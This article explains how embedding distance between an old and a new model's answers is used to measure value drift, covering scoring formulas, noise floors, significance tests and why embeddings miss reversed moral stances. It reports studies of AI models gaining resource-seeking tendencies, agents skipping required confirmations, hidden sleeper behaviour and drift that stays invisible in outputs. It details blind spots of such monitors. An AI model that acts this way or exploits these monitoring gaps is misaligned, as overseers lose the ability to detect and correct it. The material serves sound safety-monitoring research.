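# Embedding distance between old and new responses as a measure of value drift in AI models

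## What is being measured, and how a text becomes a vector

Embedding distance measures how different two texts are, after a program has turned each text into a list of numbers. Researchers use it to monitor large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They put the same questions to an old and a new version of a model, measure the distance between the two answers to each question, and report the result as drift. Even if the questions concern right and wrong, drift does not necessarily mean that the model's values have changed, because the answers can differ in many other ways.

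### Value drift

Value drift is a change over time in what a model endorses, refuses or prioritises, as shown by its judgements and choices. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) use a similar definition in *Value Drifts*. They count a prompt as value-laden if answering it requires a normative judgement, not just factual recall. "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" qualifies, while "What is the current immigration rate?" does not. They classify the stance of each answer as support, neutral or oppose. They define a model's value on a topic as the average probability of each stance over many prompts, and drift as the difference between two such averages.

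Fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples, moved these averages quickly. The probability that the small open model Llama-3-3B gave a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 after fine-tuning on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The same model instead moved towards support, by 0.15, after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and responses. Neither dataset was designed around immigration policy. Such side effects can also be dangerous. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The harmful advice increased their tendency to choose options that expanded their own resources and to comply with harmful requests far more than correct advice did.

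People who use a model through its provider have a further reason to look for drift, because the provider can change the model without renaming it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that ChatGPT models behaved dramatically differently in mid-August and early October, even though they were accessed through the same API and under the same version names. Versions released under different numbers can differ just as much. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had successive versions of Claude Opus review the same research papers. Told to pass roughly the top 30%, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. Changing the instructions or the software around the model changed any one version's acceptance rate by at most 25 percentage points.

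Behaviour can also drift with no change to the model. AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) increasingly keep notes from one session to the next. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) let agents write such notes during harmless coding chores in which a user had told them to stop asking for confirmation. In later, simulated high-stakes tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without the required check in 66 to 81% of episodes, compared with less than 1% without the notes. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) likewise describes safe behaviour decaying as agents accumulate experience. Such a change counts as drift because the definition above goes by choices. But a judgement can change for reasons other than values, and an agent like this may only have picked up a mistaken belief about what its user permits, with its priorities unchanged.

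### Knowledge, ability and manner

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compares the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number is prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the average length of its answers fell from 638.3 characters to 3.9. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the drop in accuracy to the June version not reasoning step by step when prompted to. The text of almost every answer changed, but these changes did not concern values. GPT-4 also became less likely to answer sensitive questions, and a change in what a model refuses does count as value drift.

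The study could tell these changes apart because it recorded accuracy, willingness to answer and length separately. It also recorded how often the final answers of two versions disagreed, ignoring the rest of the text. Embedding distance instead compares the whole texts and gives a single number.

A change in knowledge is harder to distinguish from a change in values. A model that learns that a policy failed may stop supporting it, even if the model gives every outcome the same weight as before.

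The way a model writes and the judgements it makes can change independently. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, had five chatbot configurations score 40 actions of US presidents and 15 hypothetical reforms twice a day for 30 days, with a short comment on each. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote comments about 16% longer than usual while its scores for the presidential actions hardly changed, though it rated the reforms as having somewhat smaller effects. On five days, Claude Opus 5's scores shifted towards zero while its comments kept their usual length. At one of its two settings, the average size of its scores fell from 2.80 to 2.04 on a scale that runs to 5. Words of doubt became about twice as frequent, but still appeared in only one comment in eight.

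Even a reversal from yes to no is not clear evidence of value drift. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) gave ten models moral dilemmas and asked whether they approved of a course of action and, separately, whether they opposed it. A model with a settled judgement would answer yes to one question and no to the other. With its reasoning mode off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned strongly towards "no" on both. Huang traced this to the word "no" itself and to the order of the printed options, and found no clear tendency to reject the proposition. An update that altered only this habit would change many yes/no answers without changing the model's values.

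### From text to vector

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a text and lets us compare it with other texts geometrically. An embedding model, which is separate from the language model under study, produces the embedding and serves as the measuring instrument.

*On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that nearly all current embedding models share. The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the type of neural network that chatbots also use, then computes a vector for each token, taking the surrounding tokens into account. A pooling step merges these vectors into one. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) averages them by default, so (1, 2), (3, 0) and (2, 4) would become (2, 2). Real embeddings commonly contain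 several hundred numbers or more.

Averaging alone does not give a good measure of how similar two texts are. Reimers and Gurevych compared the similarity of embeddings with ratings of how closely pairs of sentences are related. Averages from BERT, a general-purpose language network, without further training had a mean rank correlation of 0.55 with the ratings across seven datasets. Training on labelled pairs of sentences raised the correlation to 0.75.

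The usual form of this training today is contrastive learning. Each example consists of a text x, a partner text y⁺ that counts as related to it, and several unrelated texts yᵢ⁻. Training adjusts the network so as to lower the following quantity:

loss = −log ( exp(s(x, y⁺)/τ) / [ exp(s(x, y⁺)/τ) + Σᵢ exp(s(x, yᵢ⁻)/τ) ] )

Here s is a similarity score, normally the cosine, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. If x is much more similar to its partner than to any of the unrelated texts, the fraction is close to 1 and the loss close to 0. Training on many examples moves partners close together and unrelated texts far apart. The pairs include articles with their titles and forum questions with their answers. Two texts therefore count as similar if they share what these partners have in common, which is more often a topic than an opinion.

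### Cosine distance

The standard way to compare two embeddings a and b is by the angle between them:

cosine similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

cosine distance(a, b) = 1 − cosine similarity(a, b)

The product a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), then a · b = 12 + 12 = 24 and both vectors have length 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96 and the distance is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. Doubling b to (8, 6) leaves the distance at 0.04 because only direction matters. Replacing b with (4, −3) makes the product 0 and the distance 1. The distance reaches its maximum of 2 when the vectors point in opposite directions, such as (3, 4) and (−3, −4). Distances between real texts cover only part of this range because many embedding models produce vectors that point in a narrow set of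 directions, a property called anisotropy.

*Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) uses this formula to follow conversations between two models, and describes the distance as a difference in semantic content that does not depend on the exact words. The formula does not guarantee this independence. Whether wording affects the distance depends on how the embedding model arranges texts, and some differences in wording may affect it while others do not.

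### The basic procedure and its appeal

An evaluator asks the current version of a model a fixed set of questions about values and saves the answers. After the update, the evaluator asks the new version the same questions in the same wording. An embedding model turns both answers to each question into vectors, and the cosine distance between them gives one number per question. *SAHOO* (2026) makes nearly the same comparison between a baseline response and a later one, but halves the distance so that values run from 0 to 1. Even an unchanged model words its answers differently from one run to the next, so the distances have a noise floor above zero.

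The procedure takes little computing time. Reimers and Gurevych could embed 10,000 sentences in about five seconds on 2019 hardware. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, used embeddings to look for hidden behaviour that someone had planted in a model. They needed 8 milliseconds to embed an answer and 450 to generate it. The usual alternative is to have another language model read and classify every answer. Bhatia and colleagues did this with GPT-4o and limited their test set to 550 questions because of the expense.

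Measuring embedding distance requires no labeled answers and no access to the internals of the model under study. Wang (2026) says *Nautilus Compass* uses embeddings because users of closed models such as Claude and GPT-4 cannot use methods that read internal activations, though Wang's tool embeds the user's prompts, not the model's answers. But a model's answers can hide a change that is visible in its internals. One of Kaplan's two models reasons step by step before it answers. Even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful, its answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice, while readings of its internal state had moved steadily. The shift appeared in the answers once Kaplan switched the reasoning off. With the reasoning on, an embedding of those answers would have contained no information that the AI scorers lacked.

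The remaining advantage of embedding distance is that it doesn't use a language model as a judge. Such judges are often online services, and *Who Drifted* (2026) points out that a new version or an unannounced policy change can alter their scoring, so an alarm may come from a change in the judge rather than in the system under test. An embedding model with stored, fixed weights avoids this problem, but it is unclear how much this matters. Kaplan found that most of the noise in his measurements came from the tested models, not the judge, and he argues that a judge's constant biases cancel when it rates a model before and after a change. In Huang's study, judges from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the free-text decisions that both had scored. *Who Drifted* also proposes detecting changes in a judge by repeatedly rescoring a fixed set of items with human labels. Researchers can also instruct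 a judge to look for the verdict and ignore the phrasing, whereas the basic embedding procedure has no such step.

### Three answers to one question

Suppose the fixed set contains this question: "A nurse discovers that a colleague gave a patient the wrong dose. The patient was not harmed, and the colleague begs her to keep quiet. Should she report it?" Here are an old answer and two possible new ones.

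- Old answer: "Yes, she should report the error, because patient safety matters more than loyalty to a colleague."
- Reworded answer: "It is right to tell the ward manager: protecting the sick comes before shielding a friend at work."
- Reversed answer: "No, she should not report the error, because patient safety matters less than loyalty to a colleague."

The reworded answer shares only "to", "the" and "a" with the old one, and its verdict is the same. The reversed answer keeps fourteen of the old answer's sixteen words in their original order, and its verdict is the opposite. Only an update that produced the reversed answer would have changed what the model endorses. A distance that tracks values must therefore satisfy

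distance(old, reversed) > distance(old, reworded)

One can build such a set of three answers for any value question, and the rate of failure over many questions would matter more than any single failure. Where the inequality fails, an update that changed only the phrasing gets a higher drift figure than one that reversed the model's moral judgement.

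## From single distances to a drift score

An evaluator may ask both versions of the model hundreds of questions about values and collect several answers to each, so a single drift score has to combine many cosine distances. The three common ways to combine them can give different scores for the same answers.

### Three scores

The simplest score needs one answer per question from each version. For m questions, where a_q and b_q are the embeddings of the old and new answers to question q:

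paired distance = (1/m) Σ_q d(a_q, b_q)

If each version has answered the same question several times, the evaluator can compare every old answer to it with every new one. With n old answers a₁, …, aₙ and k new answers b₁, …, bₖ:

all-pairs distance = (1/nk) Σᵢ Σⱼ d(aᵢ, bⱼ)

Another option is to average the old embeddings into a centroid ā and the new ones into a centroid b̄, and to measure one distance between the two averages:

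centroid distance = d(ā, b̄)

Research on changes in word meaning has long used the last two scores, with one embedding for each occurrence of a word in older and newer texts. *UiO-UvA at SemEval-2020 Task 1* (2020) tried both, though it used the reciprocal of the cosine between centroids instead of subtracting the cosine from one. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes the centroid distance for monitoring AI agents, comparing the average embedding of their recent written reasoning with the average from an approved set of runs.

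If the model produces its answers independently, the paired and all-pairs distances estimate the same quantity, because on average it doesn't matter which old answer is compared with which new one. The all-pairs distance varies less because it uses every combination. The centroid distance estimates a different quantity, because averaging the answers first removes much of the variation among them. Evaluators should compute the centroid distance separately for each question and then average the results, because with a single centroid for all questions, a shift on euthanasia could cancel an opposite shift on immigration.

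All three scores can hide a small number of important changes. In an invented example, the typical distance across 200 questions is 0.12. An update reverses the model's judgement on four of them, and the distance on those four rises to 0.20. The mean over all 200 rises only to 0.1216. A slight change of phrasing that added 0.005 to every distance would raise the mean to 0.125, an increase about three times as large. Listing the distance for each question would make the four reversals stand out, unless rewording had produced larger distances on other questions.

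The same thing happens among the answers to one question. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection*, point out that the bulk of the embeddings dominates the all-pairs distance, making it less sensitive to a small new group, and that a centroid reduces each set to one point. They propose matching each embedding with its nearest counterpart in the other set and averaging those minimum distances in both directions. Answers with a close match then add little to the score, so an answer unlike anything the old version produced stands out more. In tests on word meanings with general multilingual embedding models, the new score had a rank correlation of about 0.40 with human ratings of change, compared with about 0.35 for the two older scores. This gain is modest and may not carry over to answers about values.

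### The noise floor

A language model normally chooses each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. This randomness is one source of the noise floor, which is the distance between an unchanged model's repeated answers to the same prompt.

Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, measured this variation in two unchanged models, GPT-4o-mini on OpenAI's servers and Llama 3.1 8B on a local machine. The prompts asked for summaries, advice, short texts under light constraints, texts in a given style, and texts under strict constraints. One set had 100 prompts with 30 runs each, and another had 25 prompts with 20 runs each. Nicholson repeated a prompt exactly, reworded it slightly, or fed the previous answer back in, at temperatures of 0 and 0.7.

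The study uses word overlap rather than embeddings. Its main measures are the number of distinct answers divided by the number of runs, and the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words two answers share divided by the number that appear in either.

| Model and temperature | Distinct answers, exact repeats | Word overlap, exact repeats | Word overlap, reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
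| GPT-4o-mini, 0 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 0 | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

Even at temperature 0, where users often expect identical output, GPT-4o-mini produced the equivalent of about seven different texts in thirty runs. At 0.7, nearly every run gave a new text. Nicholson suggests that some of the variation at temperature 0 comes from the servers and software that run a model rather than the model itself. Rewording a prompt at temperature 0 also lowered the overlap between responses considerably, so an evaluator who edits the questions between model versions will add distance that the update didn't cause.

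These figures cannot serve as a noise floor for cosine distance. Word overlap counts a harmless paraphrase as a difference, as Nicholson acknowledges, but an embedding model may place the two texts close together. The study also covers only two small models and includes no questions about values.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of the floor for embedding distances. The researchers collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to one request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8, which puts the floor below 0.2. Answers from different models to the same request had average distances of 0.18 to 0.29. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection, which were mostly to different requests, had distances of 0.8 to 0.9. Changing the request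 thus affected the distance far more than changing the model.

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) allows a more direct comparison. Twelve models from four companies each proposed ten new hypotheses for every paper in two collections. For materials science papers, the average distance was 0.28 between repeated answers from one model and 0.36 between answers from different companies' models. For biology papers, the figures were 0.24 and 0.31. Repeated answers from one model were thus more than three-quarters as far apart as answers from different companies' models. Updating a model may well change its answers less than switching to another company's model would, in which case the distance between old and new responses would exceed the floor set by repeated answers by even less.

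Requests for metaphors and hypotheses invite varied answers. For a plain moral question, the embedding distance between repeated answers from the same version is probably smaller, and it will differ from question to question. An evaluator therefore needs several answers to each question from each version, and has to collect the old version's answers before the provider withdraws it. With only one answer per version, the evaluator can't tell whether a difference comes from the update or from ordinary variation between runs.

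Any measure of drift has a noise floor, even one that ignores wording. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 multiple-choice questions from opinion polls and found that 27% of its choices changed between the March and June versions. When they ran each version twice, the choices differed between runs on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so randomness alone could not explain the change.

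### Subtracting the noise floor

The all-pairs distance includes the full noise floor, no matter how many answers the evaluator collects. The natural correction is to subtract the distances within each version from the distance between versions. For cosine distance, this correction has a simple geometric meaning.

Scale every embedding to length 1, which leaves all cosine distances as they were. The distance between two answers is then d(a, b) = 1 − a · b. The average of the products over all pairs equals the product of the averages:

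(1/nk) Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ · bⱼ = ā · b̄

*Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift* (2023) uses this fact to save computation, since one average vector can replace a whole training set. Write D(old, new) for the all-pairs distance, and D(old, old) and D(new, new) for the mean distances within each version, counting each answer's distance of zero from itself. Then:

D(old, new) = 1 − ā · b̄

D(old, old) = 1 − ‖ā‖²

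D(new, new) = 1 − ‖b̄‖²

Doubling the first and subtracting the other two makes the ones cancel:

2D(old, new) − D(old, old) − D(new, new) = ‖ā‖² + ‖b̄‖² − 2 ā · b̄ = ‖ā − b̄‖²

The corrected score is therefore the squared Euclidean distance between the two centroids. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a general form of this quantity, the maximum mean discrepancy, which also works with many numerical descriptions of text other than embeddings.

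Here is an invented example. Each version answers a question ten times. Two different answers from the same version are 0.12 apart on average, for the old version and the new one alike, and an old and a new answer are 0.13 apart. The excess is

2 × 0.13 − 0.12 − 0.12 = 0.02

An evaluator who reported only the 0.13 would mostly be reporting the noise floor. The excess counts the gap between 0.13 and 0.12 twice, so the update added only 0.01 on the original distance scale.

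The example leaves out each answer's distance from itself, while the identity includes it. The difference matters with small samples. Here, self-comparisons would make up one in ten of the comparisons within a version, so including them lowers the within-version mean from 0.12 to 0.108 and raises the score from 0.02 to 0.044. An unchanged model, with a mean distance of 0.12 both within and between versions, would score 0.024 instead of zero, because two finite samples hardly ever have exactly the same centroid. Leaving out the self-comparisons, as Gao and colleagues do, removes this surplus on average, but the score can then occasionally fall slightly below zero.

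The centroid distance has the same problem. Its noise floor shrinks as the number of answers grows, so a score from ten answers is not comparable with one from a hundred. *Recursive Governance* therefore draws pairs of samples from the approved runs, matching the sizes of the two sets in use, and sets the alarm threshold from the distances between them. Comparing two halves of the approved runs instead would set the threshold too low and cause constant false alarms. With 1,000 approved runs and 50 recent ones, the noise is proportional to 1/1000 + 1/50 = 0.021, but for two halves of 500 it is proportional to only 1/500 + 1/500 = 0.004.

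### Changes that leave the centroid in place

The corrected score depends only on the two centroids, so it misses any change that leaves the centroid where it was. For example, the centroid may not move when answers split into two opposite camps.

In this invented example, each embedding has three entries, which stand for topic, tone and stance. Real embeddings do not separate these so neatly. A neutral answer in an ordinary tone is (1, 0, 0). A formal neutral answer is (0.8, 0.6, 0), and a casual one is (0.8, −0.6, 0). An answer for a policy in an ordinary tone is (0.8, 0, 0.6), and an answer against it in the same tone is (0.8, 0, −0.6).

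| Old answers | New answers | All-pairs distance | Centroid distance | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All neutral, ordinary tone | All for | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| All neutral, ordinary tone | Half for, half against | 0.20 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Half formal, half casual, all neutral | Half for, half against | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Half formal, half casual, all neutral | The same as before | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |

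In the first two rows, every new answer has moved equally far from the old ones. The corrected score is 0.40 when the answers all move the same way. When they split, it is a tenth of that and the centroid distance is zero. The last two rows have identical scores on all three measures, even though the model has gone from neutral to taking sides in every answer in the third row and has not changed at all in the fourth. The stance probabilities that Bhatia and colleagues calculated would separate these two cases, since the share of neutral answers falls from 1 to 0 in the third row and stays at 1 in the fourth.

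The formula "twice the distance between sets minus the distances within them" is known in statistics as the energy distance. *Kernel k-Groups via Hartigan's Method* (2017) notes that with squared straight-line distances it is zero whenever the two averages agree, but with ordinary straight-line distances it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Cosine distance has the blind spot because, for vectors of length 1, it is half the squared straight-line distance. Taking the square root of twice each cosine distance before averaging removes the blind spot and gives a score of about 0.50 for the third row and 0 for the fourth. The code in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025), which applies an energy distance to embedded answers, uses cosine distance by default and so has the same blind spot.

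The remedy detects a change in how the answers are spread, but not its cause. If the third entry stood for formatting instead of stance, the score would still be 0.50.

### Testing whether the excess is due to chance

Even a corrected score will rarely be exactly zero for an unchanged model. A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a score as high as the observed one:

1. Compute the drift score from the real old and new answers.
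2. For each question, put the old and new answers together, shuffle the labels "old" and "new", and compute the score again.
3. Repeat this many times, for example 1,000.
4. Take the share of shuffles whose score is at least as high as the real one. This share is the p-value.

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) uses the same reasoning to test whether changing a prompt changes the answers. If the change has no effect, both groups of answers come from the same distribution, so every way of assigning the group labels is equally likely. A real score higher than nearly all the shuffled ones is evidence that the change had an effect.

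The shuffling has to stay within each question. An answer about a nurse's mistake and an answer about immigration are far apart whichever version wrote them, so moving answers between questions would fill the comparison with distances that reflect topic. The procedure can work with few answers per question if there are many questions. With two answers from each version, there are only six ways to assign the labels for one question, but 6⁵⁰ ways for 50 questions.

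An evaluator who still has access to the old version can instead draw many pairs of fresh samples from it and compute the score for each pair. This directly shows how much the score varies when the model hasn't changed. Gao and colleagues used this method for their main results. The permutation test avoids the extra sampling but may miss more real changes.

The p-value applies to the questions in the set. To show how much the average score might differ for other questions of the same kind, the evaluator needs error bars, which usually come from the bootstrap. From a set of 50 questions, the evaluator draws 50 at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recomputes the average. After perhaps 2,000 repetitions, the error bars span the middle 95% of these averages.

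Each draw should take a whole question with all its answers. Twenty answers about the nurse provide little information about other moral questions, so treating 50 questions with 20 answers each as 1,000 independent observations would make the interval too narrow, by a factor of up to √20, or about 4.5. Kaplan resamples whole questions for the same reason, since his paraphrases of a question get related answers. Similarly, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, resampled models instead of pairs because their 703 pairs came from only 38 models. Resampling single answers would also put copies of the same answer into a set, and the zero distance between copies would lower the apparent noise floor.

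### What a significant score means

A significant score shows that the answers changed, but not necessarily because the model's values did. The permutation test assumes that the old and new answers come from the same distribution, and any difference that affects the score, including a change in length, can lead to a rejection of that assumption.

Gao and colleagues found that even small changes to a model can make its answers detectably different. Their most effective test counted the positions at which two answers contained the same token, and did not use embeddings. With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, it had a median power (the chance of detecting a real change) of 77.4% when someone had stored a model's weights at lower precision, which makes the model cheaper to run, or had added a hidden statistical watermark to its output. They also fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on computer code and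 had it continue paragraphs from Wikipedia. After only 42 training steps, the test detected the change more than half the time. None of these changes were aimed at the model's values, and none of the prompts were about values.

A test on embeddings would not necessarily react to the same things. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* notes that its method can detect only differences that appear in the similarity scores. The test will therefore also miss a change in values that hardly moves the embeddings.

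A smaller p-value does not mean a larger change. With enough answers, even the excess of 0.02 in the invented example would become significant, so reports should include the size of the score alongside the p-value. The size is also an uncertain guide to how much a model has changed. Gao and colleagues compared their distance with differences in accuracy on programming tasks, where software can check every answer, and found that the distance accounted for about 39% of the variation in those differences. In several comparisons, the distance was large even though both versions had similarly low accuracy, because one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense.

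## Why opposite moral positions can lie close together

When a language model reverses its answer to a moral question, the answer's embedding can move less than it would if only the tone changed. Subtracting the noise floor does not solve this, because the problem comes from what embedding models learn to treat as similar.

### What embedding models learn to match

Contrastive training rewards a shared topic more than a shared opinion, which is useful for search. Someone who types "Should a nurse report a colleague's mistake?" wants to see arguments for and against reporting it. A good search model places pages on both sides near the question, and so fairly near each other.

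The problem starts before this training. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes it to the distributional hypothesis, the idea that a word's meaning can be inferred from the words around it. Networks that learn from context give similar representations to words that occur in similar contexts, as opposites often do. For example, both "right" and "wrong" fit the sentence "It is ___ to report a colleague."

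The human ratings that researchers use to check embedding models also depend first on topic. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) describes the usual scale, on which a pair of texts gets 0 if the topics differ, a higher score if the topic and some details match, and 1 if the texts are equivalent. The scale has no separate score for contradiction, so two texts that contradict each other about the same nurse and the same mistake can score well above zero.

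Some training does push contradictory sentences apart. SimCSE, a 2021 method mentioned in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026), treats them as unrelated texts in contrastive learning. But contradictory sentences in ordinary training data usually differ in wording too, so a network can learn to separate them without learning much about stance.

### A model with topic, stance and style

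A simple model shows how little reversing a stance can change an embedding. Suppose that an embedding of length 1 is the sum of a topic part, a stance part and a style part, all perpendicular to each other, so that their squared lengths add up to 1. In this invented example, topic makes up 88% of the squared length, stance 2% and style 10%.

Because the parts are perpendicular, the cosine between two such embeddings is the sum of the dot products of matching parts. A part that stays the same adds its full share, one that flips to the opposite direction subtracts its share, and one that becomes perpendicular to its old direction adds nothing.

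| Change in the answer | Topic | Stance | Style | Cosine | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance reversed | 0.88 | −0.02 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Style replaced | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Stance reversed and style replaced | 0.88 | −0.02 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Topic replaced | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Completely reversing the model's position gives a distance of 0.04, while keeping the position and changing the style gives 0.10. In general, a reversal gives a distance of twice the stance share, and a new style gives a distance equal to the style share. The reversed answer is therefore farther away than the restyled one only if the stance share is more than half the style share, which here means more than 5%.

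A complete reversal is also the largest possible change in the stance part. If the model moves from support to neutrality, the stance part disappears and the distance is only about 0.01. The shifts on immigration that Bhatia and colleagues measured were partly of this kind.

With enough answers, an evaluator can detect a distance of 0.04. But if the update also changes the style consistently, the evaluator can't tell from the distance alone how much of it, if any, comes from the change in stance.

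Real embeddings don't divide into perpendicular parts as neatly as assumed here. An embedding model may represent a hesitant tone partly along the same directions as disapproval, so a change of tone looks like a change of stance. Stance may also need more than one direction. When Blair and colleagues fitted maps from embeddings to people's votes, accuracy kept rising until the maps had about 20 dimensions.

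### Reversed opinions against reworded ones

Blair and colleagues use nearly the same decomposition, with one part for stance and values and a perpendicular part for everything else. They compare an original text with a reworded version that keeps its opinion and with a reversed version that keeps its wording. With the invented shares, the difference between the two cosines is

cos(original, reworded) − cos(original, reversed) = 0.04 − 0.10 = −0.06

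The stance part of the embedding adds 0.02 to the reworded text's cosine similarity with the original and subtracts 0.02 from the reversed text's, a difference of 0.04. The rest of the embedding contributes 0.10 more to the reversed text's similarity than to the reworded text's. Plain cosine gives both parts equal weight, so the reversed text scores 0.06 closer to the original.

They then tested this on real embedding models, using opinions that people had written in surveys and online discussions about subjects such as abortion, Brexit and the minimum wage. GPT-4o wrote a reworded and a reversed version of each opinion. One participant had written that "it should be legal" because religion has no place in politics. The reversed version changed "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place". The embedding model sentence-T5-XL placed this reversed version closer to the original (a distance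 of 0.13) than a rewording that called for laws free of religious influence (0.18).

On 875 such sets, the four embedding models put the reworded version closer in the following share of cases. Guessing would give 50%.

| Embedding model | Reworded version closer |
|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 48.3% |
| e5-large-v2 | 26.7% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 8.2% |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 6.3% |

The three answers about the nurse illustrated this inequality, and the last two models violated it more than nine times in ten. The test is deliberately hard, because GPT-4o had instructions to change the words as much as possible in one version and as little as possible in the other. Updating a language model would rarely produce such extreme pairs. The figures therefore show that these models track wording rather than stance when the two conflict, but they don't measure how often that would happen in practice.

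### Negation

Results from tests of negation are more mixed. Cao took pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity and used a program to negate the first sentence of each pair. Cao then checked whether the original first sentence was closer to its partner or to its negation.

In one pair, the original sentence is "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", and its partner says that a polar bear study may boost the fight against obesity. People rated the two as almost equivalent, at 0.96 out of 1, but eight of nine embedding models placed the original closer to its negation than to its partner, and the ninth placed it equally far from both. The original's distance ranged from 0.03 to 0.07 for the negation and from 0.05 to 0.18 for the partner.

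Unlike in this example, the original was usually closer to a close paraphrase than to its negation. This held in about 77% of the pairs that people had rated above 0.8. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, which were roughly equivalent but differed in some important information, the negation was closer about half the time. For pairs on different topics, the negation was closer in 99% of cases. On average, these models place a sentence's negation about as close to it as a loose paraphrase.

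Three of the embedding models that Blair and colleagues tested also appear in Cao's study, where they scored much higher. BGE-large-en-v1.5 chose correctly in 80% of Cao's cases but 6% of Blair's, e5-large-v2 in 77% and 27%, and all-mpnet-base-v2 in 71% and 8%. This is probably because Cao's paraphrases mostly stay close to the original wording, while the ones GPT-4o wrote for Blair and colleagues use deliberately different wording. An embedding model can therefore pass a negation test and still fail when the paraphrase changes more of the words.

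Answers from language models may fall between these two tests. In Nicholson's study, two runs of the same unchanged model at temperature 0.7 shared only about half their words, so wording can vary considerably without any change in the model's values.

An embedding model can place a sentence very close to its negation. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026) made two versions of a long sentence about research grants, changing the statement that funding "may be available" to "may very well be available" in one and "may not be available" in the other. With SONAR, a multilingual embedding model, the original sentence had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the first version and 0.98 with the negated one.

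This single example is not ideal, because "may be available" and "may not be available" can both be true, whereas "should report" and "should not report" conflict. The negated version also adds only one word to a sentence of more than 40 words, while the affirmative version adds two.

The same paper contains evidence in favour of cosine distance. Kersting and colleagues had a language model rewrite thousands of sentences from US federal regulations, either with slightly different wording or with a contradictory or distorted meaning. They searched the original regulations for the closest match to each rewritten passage. By cosine distance, a distorted passage was farther from its match than a faithful one about 92% of the time. At the thresholds they chose, however, they still missed a quarter of the distorted passages that they classified. The task also favoured cosine distance, because the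 faithful versions had to stay very close to the original wording.

Some newer embedding models handle negation much better than others. Cao used a harder benchmark, SemAntoNeg, in which the model must find the correct paraphrase among three sentences that combine negations with opposites, so that "not safe" has to match "dangerous". Random guessing would score 33%. Two older embedding models scored 31% and 35%, and eight more recent ones averaged 59%. The best model, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, is built on a large language model and scored 82%.

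A large embedding model built on a language model can still score poorly. SFR-Embedding-2_R is about as large and is also built on a language model, but it scored 59%. A smaller model from the gte-Qwen2 family scored 55%.

### Stance is present but has little weight

Several results suggest that embeddings contain more information about stance than the cosine between them shows. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined text encoders that match captions with images. Adding "not" to a concept's name moved its embedding by 31% of the embedding's length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts.

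A shift that large still barely changes the cosine. For embeddings of length 1, the cosine distance is half the square of the shift, or 0.31²/2 = 0.048. In the simple model, this would correspond to a stance share of 2.4%. The figure is only a rough guide for answers to moral questions, because a caption containing "not" is very different from a reasoned answer.

Cao made embeddings more sensitive to negation without retraining the embedding models. The method multiplies each entry of an embedding by a weight, which is larger for entries that help separate paraphrases from negations. With 200 training examples, average accuracy on SemAntoNeg rose from 59% to 74%. Gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct also improved, from 82% to 87%.

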